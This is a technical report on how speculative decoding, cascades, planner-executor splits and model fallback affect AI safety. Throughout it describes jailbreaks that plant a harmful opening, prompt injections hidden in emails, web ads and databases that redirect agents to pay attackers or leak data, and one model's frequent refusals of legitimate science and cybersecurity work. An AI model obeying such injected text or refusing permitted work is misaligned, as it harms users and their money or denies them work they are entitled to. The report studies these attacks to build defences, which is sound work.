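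This pattern makes sense. The two models already agree about most steps in a mathematics problem, so a looser check has few extra words to let through. But they disagree sharply about harmful requests, so a strict check keeps rejecting the draft and gains almost no speed. A looser check is faster there because it lets the draft model comply. The averages include some very cautious settings, and a developer might gain more from a well-tuned version of FLy. Still, with models of this size, several methods lost a lot of safety for very little useful speed.

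MARS was the best compromise for Qwen3. It was slightly faster than lossless checking at both programming and mathematics, and nearly as safe against jailbreaks. With the Llama models, however, it was noticeably less safe than lossless checking, so a developer can't assume a rule that is safe for one pair of models will be safe for another.

### Why the first words matter most

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much lossy checking can change a system's average score:

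change in score ≤ D₁ × I₁ + D₂ × I₂ + D₃ × I₃ + …

Each D is the distance between the system's probabilities and the target model's at one position in the answer. Each I is the most that the choice of word at that position can change the expected score. A deviation affects the expected score only if it happens where the choice of word can change that score.

In the two-word example, adding 0.2 to the chance of keeping a word raised the rate of complying from 5% to 17%, so D is 0.12 for the first word. If 90% of answers that begin by complying are harmful, compared with 5% of those that begin by refusing, then I is 0.85. This word can therefore raise the rate of harmful answers by up to 0.12 × 0.85, or about 10 percentage points. The same deviation at the fiftieth word, where the choice might change the chance of harm by only one percentage point, could raise the rate by about a tenth of a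 point.

The target model doesn't necessarily correct a bad opening, because it checks each later word against the text so far. Once that text begins with "Sure", the target model may assign the highest probability to continuing the answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, measured this weakness by giving models the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters then produced a harmful response 33% of the time, and Vicuna, another open model of that size, did so 68% of the time. Even perfectly strict checking of the words after the opening would let those answers through.

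Mathematics and programming differ from safety because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Zhang and colleagues estimated the importance of each position by trying several words there and having the target model finish the answer many times. Importance was concentrated in the first few words for attacks but spread fairly evenly for mathematics and programming. The lossy methods also deviated most from the target model near the start, where deviations harm safety most.

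### Checking the first few words strictly

These results suggest an easy fix. Zhang and colleagues' method, SecureSD, uses the lossless rule for the first few words and the developer's choice of lossy rule for the rest. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six lossy methods.

| Words checked strictly | Qwen3, jailbreaks | Qwen3, injections | Llama, jailbreaks | Llama, injections |
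|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 41.7% | 34.3% | 35.9% |
| The first | 6.9% | 32.7% | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| The first four | 6.0% | 24.9% | 8.3% | 25.1% |
| All (lossless) | 9.2% | 24.7% | 15.9% | 18.3% |

Strictly checking one word stopped the extra jailbreaks against Qwen3 but barely helped Llama, which needed four. Llama's probabilities differed from the target model's for longer after the first word. For prompt injection, strictly checking four words undid all of the damage to Qwen3 and about 60% of the damage to Llama. Some figures are better than those for lossless checking, which is another sign that the measurements are noisy.

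In these tests, strictly checking the first four words changed the average speed by less than 0.03 times the target model's normal speed on every benchmark, and accuracy hardly changed. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 target model, strictly checking just the first word raised jailbreak retention from 0.73 to 0.97, but the speed on those prompts fell from 1.99 to 1.75 times the target model's normal speed. A developer can accept a slowdown on jailbreak prompts more easily than one on ordinary prompts.

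On AgentDojo, the set of tool-using tasks that Bhatti and Vaddina also used, one strict word raised average retention from 0.70 to 0.81. AgentDojo's injections arrive in the middle of long tasks, so results for the office assistant might be closer to this one than to those in the table.

An attacker who knows that SecureSD checks the opening more strictly can try to delay the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 injections that told the model to repeat the original question first, while SecureSD checked the first 12 words strictly. The Qwen3 system resisted 60.5% of them, up from 41.5% without SecureSD and close to the target model's 62.5%. They explain that a good opening leads the target model to disagree with the draft model more often later, so even the loose rule rejects more of the draft. This is encouraging, but the test used one fixed trick, and an attacker who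 kept adjusting the prompt against SecureSD might do better.

Lossless checking is still the simpler choice for a system that handles harmful requests or untrusted documents. SecureSD is useful mainly to developers who have measured a worthwhile gain from lossy checking on their own work.

### Speculative cascades

A speculative cascade is lossy by design. It uses speculative decoding to run a cascade that decides word by word which model to follow, whereas an ordinary cascade's deferral rule judges a whole answer. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* because the small model is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. On translation and summarisation, an ideal rule for choosing between two models gave better results than the large model alone, which lossless decoding cannot do.

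The acceptance step is the same as before, except that the system compares the draft with a new set of probabilities instead of the target model's. At each position, a rule determines whether these come from the small model or the large one. One rule uses the small model's probabilities whenever its most likely word is probable enough. Another uses them unless the large model's most likely word has a clearly higher probability than the small model's.

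Both rules can go wrong on the two-word example. Suppose the first rule follows the small model whenever its most likely word has a probability of at least 0.5. The small model gives complying a probability of 0.6, so the system follows it and complies 60% of the time. The second rule, with a margin of 0.2, does better. The large model gives refusing a probability of 0.95, which exceeds 0.6 by more than the margin, so the system follows the large model and complies 5% of the time.

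But if the small model is 90% sure of complying, the second rule fails too, because a confident answer can still be harmful, as in an ordinary cascade. The two models are now about equally confident, and the rule ignores that they are confident of opposite things, so the system complies 90% of the time. The rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derive as the best for quality gives the same result with the same setting.

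Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. SpecCascade, their version of the method, had the lowest jailbreak retention of the six with Qwen3, and about 41% of jailbreaks succeeded. Strictly checking the first word raised its retention by 0.60, the largest improvement in the study.

In Narasimhan and Menon's Buzz Aldrin example, a rule usefully accepts the small model's "Buzz" in place of the large model's "Edwin". The developer has to make sure the same rule doesn't also accept the small model's "Sure" when the large model would have begun a refusal with "Sorry".

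### Using the small model to make the large one safer

A small model can also make a large one safer. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, in which a small model trained for safety steers a large one. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama to stop and refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, and used it to steer Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2. Training TinyLlama takes much less computation than retraining a large model.

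The system drafts with TinyLlama, then scores each candidate word by moving from the large model's probability towards the small one's:

score = large + a × (small − large)

The number a controls how much influence TinyLlama has. For the Llama models, it is 0.3 in normal operation and 0.8 when the system detects a possible attack. Suppose a jailbreak has raised the large model's probability of complying to 0.9, while TinyLlama's is only 0.1. With a at 0.3, complying scores 0.66 and refusing 0.34, so the system complies. With a at 0.8, complying scores 0.26 and refusing 0.74, so it refuses.

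The system detects a likely attack from how often the models agree. After every seven words, it counts how many of TinyLlama's drafted words were kept. On ordinary questions the two models mostly agree, at least about how to begin. When a harmful request has fooled the large model, TinyLlama starts drafting a refusal, few of its words are kept, and the system switches to the higher setting. The system then also considers a wider range of words. Normally it considers mainly words that both models rate highly, with an exception that protects the large model's top choices. Once it detects a likely attack, it considers words that either model rates highly, so TinyLlama's refusal is available even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

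| | Vicuna | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded after ten harmful tokens | 68.2% → 10.9% | 33.0% → 3.6% | 25.2% → 3.3% |
| Mathematics score | 24.6% → 22.4% | 15.9% → 13.7% | 32.3% → 26.5% |
| Time per word compared with normal | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The attacks became much less successful and the models slightly faster, but the larger Llama lost almost six points in mathematics because a much weaker model was influencing its answers. Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 20.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 20.0%, so the added caution mostly affected harmful requests. Retraining that model directly gave better protection after ten harmful tokens, with 1.2% of attacks succeeding, but it lowered the model's mathematics score further, to 11.6%, and raised its wrongful refusals to 29.6%.

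The two models must share a vocabulary, and the method works less well when their styles differ greatly, as with Vicuna and TinyLlama. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was already two years old. A current large model is harder to jailbreak and would be harmed more by a small model's influence. The method seems most useful to someone who has to run an older or poorly protected open model and can't afford to retrain it.

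In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the large model to judge safety instead, by attaching a small classifier to its internal activity. The pass that checks the quality of a drafted step then also estimates whether the step is safe. If it isn't, the system goes back to the previous step, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and has the small model try several new continuations. It keeps the one that the classifier rates safest. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being safe, five attempts have a 67% chance of including a safe one.

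SafeSpec uses the check as a safety control by inspecting the answer for harm while the system writes it, whereas lossless checking only compares the draft with what the large model would have written. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SafeSpec reduced attack success by 15% and ran 2.06 times as fast as normal on harmless work.

### Which kind of check a product uses

To tell whether a product's small model can affect its answers, a customer needs to know which acceptance rule the product uses. Google has said that AI Overviews uses speculative decoding, but the term covers both lossless and lossy checks. The rule is easier to find for open software. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* page describes its checking as lossless up to hardware precision, and a note in vLLM's code says it strictly follows Leviathan and colleagues' algorithm.

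However, a customer can't tell how strict the checking is from the name of the software. According to Zhang and colleagues, vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM all support looser checking. The version of vLLM that Kadadekar tested had a setting to switch between a strict rule and a looser one. A customer would have to ask which setting the provider uses, and whether it has changed since the provider's safety tests. Kadadekar writes that vendors' documentation gives speeds and the share of drafted words accepted, but no evidence that the model behaves the same with speculative decoding as without it.

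Developers who run their own models can get that evidence fairly easily. They can send the same harmful prompts and injected documents to the system with speculative decoding on and off, at temperature zero, and count how many refusals change. Some wording will differ anyway, since rounding alone changed about 9% of the answers in Kadadekar's study. If the refusal rate is several percentage points lower with speculative decoding on, the check is probably not removing the draft model's influence.

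A customer of a hosted open-weight model can make a similar comparison by running the same model elsewhere without a draft model, though differences in compression or standing instructions could also explain a gap in the outputs. A customer of a closed model has no separate copy to compare, so they depend on what the provider says, as they do for which model answered.

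## Whether separating planning from execution contains mistakes

In speculative decoding, the large model checks every word the small one proposes, but a planner-executor system has no such check built in. The large model may write a plan and never see what the small model read, or it may see only a report, as Opus 5 did in Wang and Mannby's tests, and miss the small model's errors. Separating the roles can still contain mistakes, but how well it does so depends on which model reads outside text, which one holds the tools, who can stop the work, and who knows what the work is for.

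### One payment, three arrangements

Suppose a small business owner tells an assistant, "Pay the invoice that Harlow Printing emailed this week." The assistant can search the inbox and make bank payments, and the genuine invoice is for $480. Anyone can email the inbox, so an attacker can expose whichever model reads it to a forged invoice or a hidden instruction.

| | Large planner, small executors | Isolated planner | Small executor, large advisor |
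|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the email | The executors, and the planner if it receives their results | A separate model with no tools | The executor, and the advisor when asked |
| Who holds the tools | The executors | Ordinary software, which follows the planner's instructions | The executor |
| Who can stop a payment | A verifier before the work starts, or the planner if the system calls it back | The software's rules, or the owner if the software asks | The executor; the advisor can only recommend stopping |
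| Who knows the whole purpose | The planner | The planner, but it never sees the email | The executor, and the advisor when asked |

When a large model writes a plan and small models carry it out, an attacker's text in an email cannot add a step if the system never changes the plan. But many systems send results back to the planner so that it can revise the plan, and those results may include the attacker's text.

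A developer can limit the damage by giving each executor only the tool for its current step, as Del Rosario and colleagues recommend. The executor that reads the email then can't make a payment, whatever instructions the email contains. But it still passes the amount and account number to the executor that pays, so a false account number would reach that executor too. For financial transactions, Del Rosario and colleagues also want the system to wait for a person's approval.

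### How an isolated planner works

The idea of a planner that never sees untrusted text comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. The payment would go like this:

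1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email from Harlow Printing and store it under the name EMAIL.
2. The controller does so, and tells the privileged model only that EMAIL now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and the account number in EMAIL.
4. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores its answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
5. The privileged model orders a payment of AMOUNT to ACCOUNT, and the controller fills in the real values.

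If the email contains an instruction to also pay someone else $5,000, the quarantined model may be completely fooled. But it can't make payments, and the privileged model never reads its answer. So the quarantined model can be small and easy to fool, as small models often are, and an email still can't add a payment. Unlike a router, which has to choose a model before the injection arrives, this design doesn't depend on guessing which model will resist the injection.

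Willison allowed one exception. The controller can show the privileged model an answer that it can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, the developer must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow the rule to different degrees. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.

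Another of the six is suited to finding invoices among files. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how any other file is handled.

### What a false email can still change

A system with an isolated planner can carry out the right steps with the wrong details. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in Willison's design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes gets the quarantined model to return a different address, and the assistant sends the document there. In the payment example, the attacker would change the account number.

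DeepMind's system, CaMeL, handles this by tracking where each value came from. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. When the program takes an account number from an email, the interpreter tags the number as coming from an outsider. A rule might then allow payments to accounts on the owner's list of suppliers but require the owner's approval for any other account, including the attacker's.

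The protection depends on how good the rules are. A dishonest supplier already on the list could change the amount from $480 to $4,800, and a rule about account numbers wouldn't catch it. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the assistant asks for approval so often that people start approving everything, a problem that both Willison and CaMeL's developers acknowledge.

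Attackers can also exploit choices within the plan. Suppose the planner's program pays an invoice if it matches an order and asks the owner if it doesn't. The quarantined model compares the two documents, so the attacker only needs to make it answer that they match. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In one of the paper's attacks on an assistant that operates a web browser, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

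Private information can leak through a step that the user asked for. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives computer-checked proofs about designs of this kind, includes an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. With tags like CaMeL's, the software blocks the reply, but an attacker who can see the blocked request and its contents may still learn something about the notes. An error message should therefore name only the tool that the software refused to run.

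### How much protection isolation gives, and what it costs

The AgentDojo tests include banking tasks much like this payment. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results on AgentDojo with two different models.

| Type of task | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks | o4-mini: tasks completed | o4-mini: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
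| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |
| Email, calendar and files | 53.8% | 0 of 560 | 81.4% | 0 of 560 |
| Workplace chat | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |

Only one of 1,898 attacks succeeded, so CaMeL protected very well against the attacks in this benchmark, but it was much less reliable at completing tasks. With Gemini, it completed almost none of the travel tasks, while another defence that also has the model write restricted code completed 64% of them with the same model. Writing a complete program before seeing any results is hard, and some models are much better at it than others.

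A developer who adopts CaMeL therefore needs a strong planner. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper, because finding a number in an email is easier than planning. It could run on the user's own computer, so the company hosting the planner never receives the email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect isolation to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, since its user rarely wants an email's contents to determine what the assistant does next. That seems right for paying a named supplier, but it is wrong for a request such as "do whatever my accountant asks in her latest email", where the planner can't know the steps without reading the email. A developer would have to either give up the isolation or have the assistant refuse such requests.

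Separating planning from execution works less well for an assistant that looks at a screen and clicks, because the planner has to prepare for screens that it will never see. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the average plan for such work had 213 lines of code and about 40 branch points, compared with 52 lines and about four branch points for AgentDojo tasks. Their isolated system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary systems. An assistant that pays through a bank's programming interface is a much better candidate for isolation than one that clicks through the bank's website.

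### When the barrier is only a convention

Putting the planner and the reader on different models doesn't isolate anything by itself. A developer could send planning to a large model, routine steps to a small one and private documents to a model on the user's own computer. Zhao and colleagues call a split like this "only a routing convention", because one call to the wrong model is enough to leak the private documents. For example, a programmer might later add a feature that sends the planner the full text of any email the small model failed to process. The planner would then be reading untrusted text, and the assistant would appear to work better. Willison also worried in 2023 that one careless addition could undo all the protection.

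LACUNA is a programming system that enforces the barrier. The model writes each action as code, and a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, checks it before it runs. The code can use only the tools the developer has made available at that point. If the payment tool isn't available while the assistant reads email, the compiler rejects any code that tries to pay.

Private text sits in a wrapper, and only code without access to files, the network or the hosted model can open it. A planner can write instructions for processing the text but can't receive the text itself.

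The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100, then makes an error on the next line. Many systems would run the subtraction before reaching the error. LACUNA runs neither line, so the balance stays at 100 and the model can safely try again.

Zhao and colleagues ran the AgentDojo attacks against LACUNA. Seven of 949 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini. LACUNA was slightly less secure than CaMeL with Gemini, though it completed more of the banking tasks (63.2%). The compiler can't check whether an allowed action is sensible, so if a step legitimately needs the payment tool, an attacker who misleads the model at that step can still misuse that tool.

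The checks also make some work harder. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap would matter to most businesses, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par.

A barrier can also fail between two systems that each enforce it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL's isolation but not by its rules about data. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

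The coordinator correctly kept the database text from its own planner, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents has this vulnerability if one of its tools returns untrusted text.

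The researchers closed this gap by sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no isolation, 0.2% with each agent isolated separately and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks evidently seldom exploit the gap, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected could target it. The fix made the system less useful, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

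### Weak planners and attacked planners

Most planner-executor systems don't isolate the planner. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the common kind, in which the planner can read the user's data and revise its plan after seeing the executor's results. They tried different pairings of models from four companies on 84 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The next table shows the share of tasks that some of these pairings completed. The stronger models are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the weaker ones are GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

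| Planner | Executor | GPT-5 models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 70.2% | 64.4% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 71.8% | 40.8% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 48.7% | 33.8% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 57.7% | 29.6% |

In both families, replacing the planner with a weaker model did more damage than replacing the executor. With the GPT-5 models, a weaker executor did no measurable damage, as developers hope when they pair a strong planner with cheap executors. With the Gemini models, the damage was almost 24 percentage points. Because the results differ this much between families, developers have to test the specific pair they plan to use.

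Dong and colleagues also wrote 120 attack tasks, covering harmful actions, leaks of private information and wasted computing resources. They first gave these to the system as if they came from the user. The six pairings tested carried out 81% to 93% of the harmful actions and 69% to 81% of the leaks. But some of these requests could come from an honest user, so complying with them isn't clearly a failure. One, for example, asks the assistant to change a bank password because the account may have been broken into.

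They then added the attacks to messages inside the system while it worked on ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the harmful actions succeeded.

| Where the attacker's text went | GPT-5-mini planner, GPT-5-nano executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's results, sent back to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

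Attacks on the planner's first input were the most successful, probably because a planner that has accepted a false goal builds it into every later step. But when Dong and colleagues rewrote the models' standing instructions instead, harmful attacks on the Gemini system succeeded about 85% of the time, whether the researchers changed the planner's instructions or the executor's.

The attacker in these tests can write directly into the system's internal messages or standing instructions. Someone who can only email the owner couldn't carry out most of these attacks, so the rates don't show how often a malicious email would succeed. The last row of the table is the closest to an email attack, because the results that an executor sends back can include text from an email. An isolated planner would never receive that text. PEAR is therefore good evidence that the planner is worth protecting, but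 it doesn't show much about how easily an outsider can reach it.

Dong and colleagues also report that pairings which completed more ordinary tasks fell for more attacks. This makes sense, since an assistant that can't complete a bank transfer can't be tricked into making one. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only three pairings in each of two model families. The best Gemini pairing completed 69% of ordinary tasks and carried out 93% of the harmful ones, while the other two completed about 64% and carried out 84% and 87%. The three GPT-5 pairings completed 69% to 72% of ordinary tasks, which is too narrow a range to show a trend. Larger models also didn't always make a pairing better at the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the smaller 2.5 Flash as its executor than with another copy of itself.

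### A small model that decides when to ask

With Anthropic's advisor tool, the small model would both read the email and hold the payment tool, and it would consult the large model only when it met a decision it couldn't handle. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *The advisor strategy*, describes this as the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a large model hands out work to small ones. The large model can also reply with a signal to stop, but only the small model can act on it.

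An advisor can make a small model much more capable. On a benchmark of difficult web research, Claude Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. The launch figures measure success and cost on research and coding tasks, so they don't show how well the advisor prevents harmful mistakes.

A mistake has to pass three tests before the advisor can prevent it:

mistakes prevented = share the executor asks about × share the advisor recognises × share where the executor takes the advice

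Suppose 100 forged invoices arrive. The executor finds 30 of them odd enough to ask the advisor about, the advisor recognises 90% of those as forged, and the executor always follows the advice. The system stops 27 forgeries and pays 73. A perfect advisor would stop only three more. If the executor had to ask before every payment, the original advisor would stop 90. The advisor therefore helps least with the mistakes that the executor doesn't notice, much as a cascade keeps a wrong answer if its small model is confident in it.

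Anthropic's documentation says that executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely in some kinds of work, particularly coding, and suggests stronger prompts. One instructs Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor before making its first change. A close variant of that prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on a web-reading benchmark by about four points.

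The executor may not follow a prompt to consult the advisor, and Anthropic's newest Sonnet and Opus models don't accept the setting that would force them to do so. A more reliable method is to program the payment tool to block any payment unless the executor has consulted the advisor since it last read an email.

Even that would only confirm that the executor consulted the advisor. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, its advice is encrypted, so the executor receives it but the developer's software can't read it to check whether the advisor recommended stopping. The developer could use Opus 4.8, which returns readable advice, or have a separate large model approve or block each payment. That model would be a verifier, and it would cost more because it would run on every payment.

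The advisor does have an advantage over a planner that depends on the executor's reports. Anthropic's servers send the transcript automatically, so the executor can't choose what the advisor sees. If the executor has misread the invoice, the advisor can see the original. But the transcript also exposes the advisor to any instructions in the email, so a sufficiently good injection could mislead both models.

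### Steps that look harmless one at a time

An executor that sees only its own step may not be able to tell that the whole task is harmful. Suppose payments above $2,000 need the owner's approval, and a dishonest employee asks the assistant to move $9,500 to an accomplice who is on the supplier list. The planner splits this into five payments of $1,900. Each executor sees one payment to a known supplier, below the limit, and has no reason to refuse. Research published in 2024 found that people can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them would do alone.

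Developers sometimes deliberately hide a task's purpose from the models that execute it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose executors are "not exposed to the original global task". Narrow instructions are easier to follow, so the executors can be small, cheap models.

Dividing the work this way can also reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 working alone with a system in which GPT-4.1 planned and the smaller GPT-4o-mini executed. GPT-4.1 alone did better on all five benchmarks. On school mathematics, for example, it scored 91.8%, compared with 57.2% for the divided system. VeriMAP, a divided system in which the planner also writes tests for each step's output, scored 93.6%.

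Xu and colleagues' tests check for correct answers, but a planner could use the same method to pass on part of a task's purpose. For the Harlow Printing invoice, it could require that this week's payments to the company total no more than $480. An executor or a simple program can apply this rule without any other information about the task. The rule wouldn't stop the dishonest employee, because a planner that had accepted the $9,500 request would write tests that allowed it. The business needs its own limit on total payments that the planner can't change.

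Another option is to show the user's original request to the executor that makes the payments. The request comes from the user rather than an email, so showing it doesn't weaken the planner's isolation. This uses a few extra tokens and gives one more model the chance to notice that five payments of $1,900 are one payment of $9,500 split up. A small executor may still miss this, but it has almost no chance of noticing without the request.

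## Whether tests and disclosure cover every path through the system

Developers still have to find out whether the whole system is safe, whatever protections they add. They mostly publish safety results for single models, but a system that chooses between two well-tested models can be safer or less safe than either.

Suppose a set of harmful requests is half plainly worded and half disguised, and models A and B each answer 2% of the set. A answers 4% of the disguised requests and none of the plain ones, while B answers 4% of the plain requests and none of the disguised ones. A router that sends disguised requests to B and plain ones to A produces no harmful answers, but a router that does the opposite produces harmful answers to 4% of the requests. The published results for A and B would be the same with either router.

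A system's failure rate is the average of its paths' failure rates, weighted by the share of requests on each path. A path's failure rate depends on which requests the router sends there, and these are rarely a fair sample of a standard test set. It also depends on the model's settings. For example, when a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls back to Sonnet 5, Anthropic turns thinking off if the request used a thinking setting that Sonnet 5 lacks. In Anthropic's computer-screen tests, prompt injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 more often with thinking off.

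Requests to a single model name can take many paths through the system. With default fallback on Anthropic's API, Fable 5.1 may answer a request itself, or either of two Opus models may take over before any output, partway through an answer, or at the start of a later turn. That makes at least seven paths. An Opus model that takes over partway through a streamed answer receives the text Fable has written but not its reasoning, a situation that testing Opus alone wouldn't recreate.

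### Sending tests down a rare path

Suppose 2% of harmful requests take a particular path. If a developer tests the system on 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, about 20 will take that path. Even if the system handles all 20 safely, the path may still be quite unsafe.

With a true failure rate of r, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. By the usual convention, the tests rule out any rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they don't rule out is

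1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tests, that is 13.9%. The developer can do much better with the same number of tests by choosing which path each one takes.

| How the developer uses 1,000 tests | Main path: tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Rare path: tests | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 980 | 0.3% | 20 | 13.9% |
| Half on each path | 500 | 0.6% | 500 | 0.6% |

Forcing tests down each path makes the estimate slightly less precise for the main path but over 20 times more precise for the rare path. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more on the rare path, the developer needs 299 tests on it with no failures. If tests were chosen at random, it would take about 15,000 to get that many on the rare path.

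Random tests are still necessary because they show how often requests take each path and whether the router chooses well. The forced tests should also use requests that could plausibly reach the path being tested. A fallback model receives requests that a classifier flagged as suspicious, so its results on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how it will handle them.

The simplest way to test the fallback path is to send flagged requests directly to the fallback model, but this misses switches that happen mid-task. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, Fable had already produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. To test mid-task switches, a developer has to replay the task up to the switch and let the fallback model continue.

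Replaying a conversation can also fail as a test, because Anthropic's API keeps a conversation on the fallback model for a while after a switch. A tester who repeats it too soon may never reach Fable.

### What outside evaluators measured when they tested Fable 5

Outside evaluators ran into these problems when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Most were measuring ability rather than safety, but they had to decide how to handle questions that Fable refused or that Opus 4.8 answered instead.

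UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, so an evaluator could mistake it for a failure at the task. When a model refuses, the software can instead stop with an error, or retry on a fallback model and record which model answered.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable before launch in support of Anthropic, counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers as part of Fable's score. The combination ranked first on its index with 64.9. Opus answered in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, whereas Anthropic's figure for ordinary use was under 5% of sessions. On a benchmark of office and professional work, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in only 2% of tasks. The share of requests that take a given path therefore depends heavily on the test set, and an evaluator can't assume it matches real traffic.

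Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because Fable refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted those refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's round-up, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. It again published both sets of scores for the next version in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

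| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers treated as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Fable 5, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1, work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 85.0% | 79.0% |

The science ranking fell from second to 94th, but the overall index barely changed. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of all the science questions, yet this was almost invisible in the average.

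The terminal results allow a rough comparison of the two paths. A fallback model helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 tasks (70%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 211 of the other 244 (86%). But 23 tasks is a small sample, and the classifiers don't choose tasks at random, so the difference may come from the tasks as much as the models.

The first kind of score describes what customers get with fallback switched on, and the second describes what API customers get if they haven't set it up. Neither shows how well Fable itself would have done on the questions it refused. Testing Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could have shown that, but outside evaluators had no general access to it.

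The evaluators came closest to reporting results by path on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. DeepLearning.AI's article gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. It also reports that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If Opus had taken over on all of those, the overall rate would be 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently. Publishing the number of tasks on each path would have resolved the discrepancy.

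The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests, because Anthropic retains Fable traffic for 30 days and would have held the foundation's private questions.

Scores can also become outdated while the model's name stays the same. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable scored 65.5% on a software engineering benchmark at launch. After Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, it scored 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

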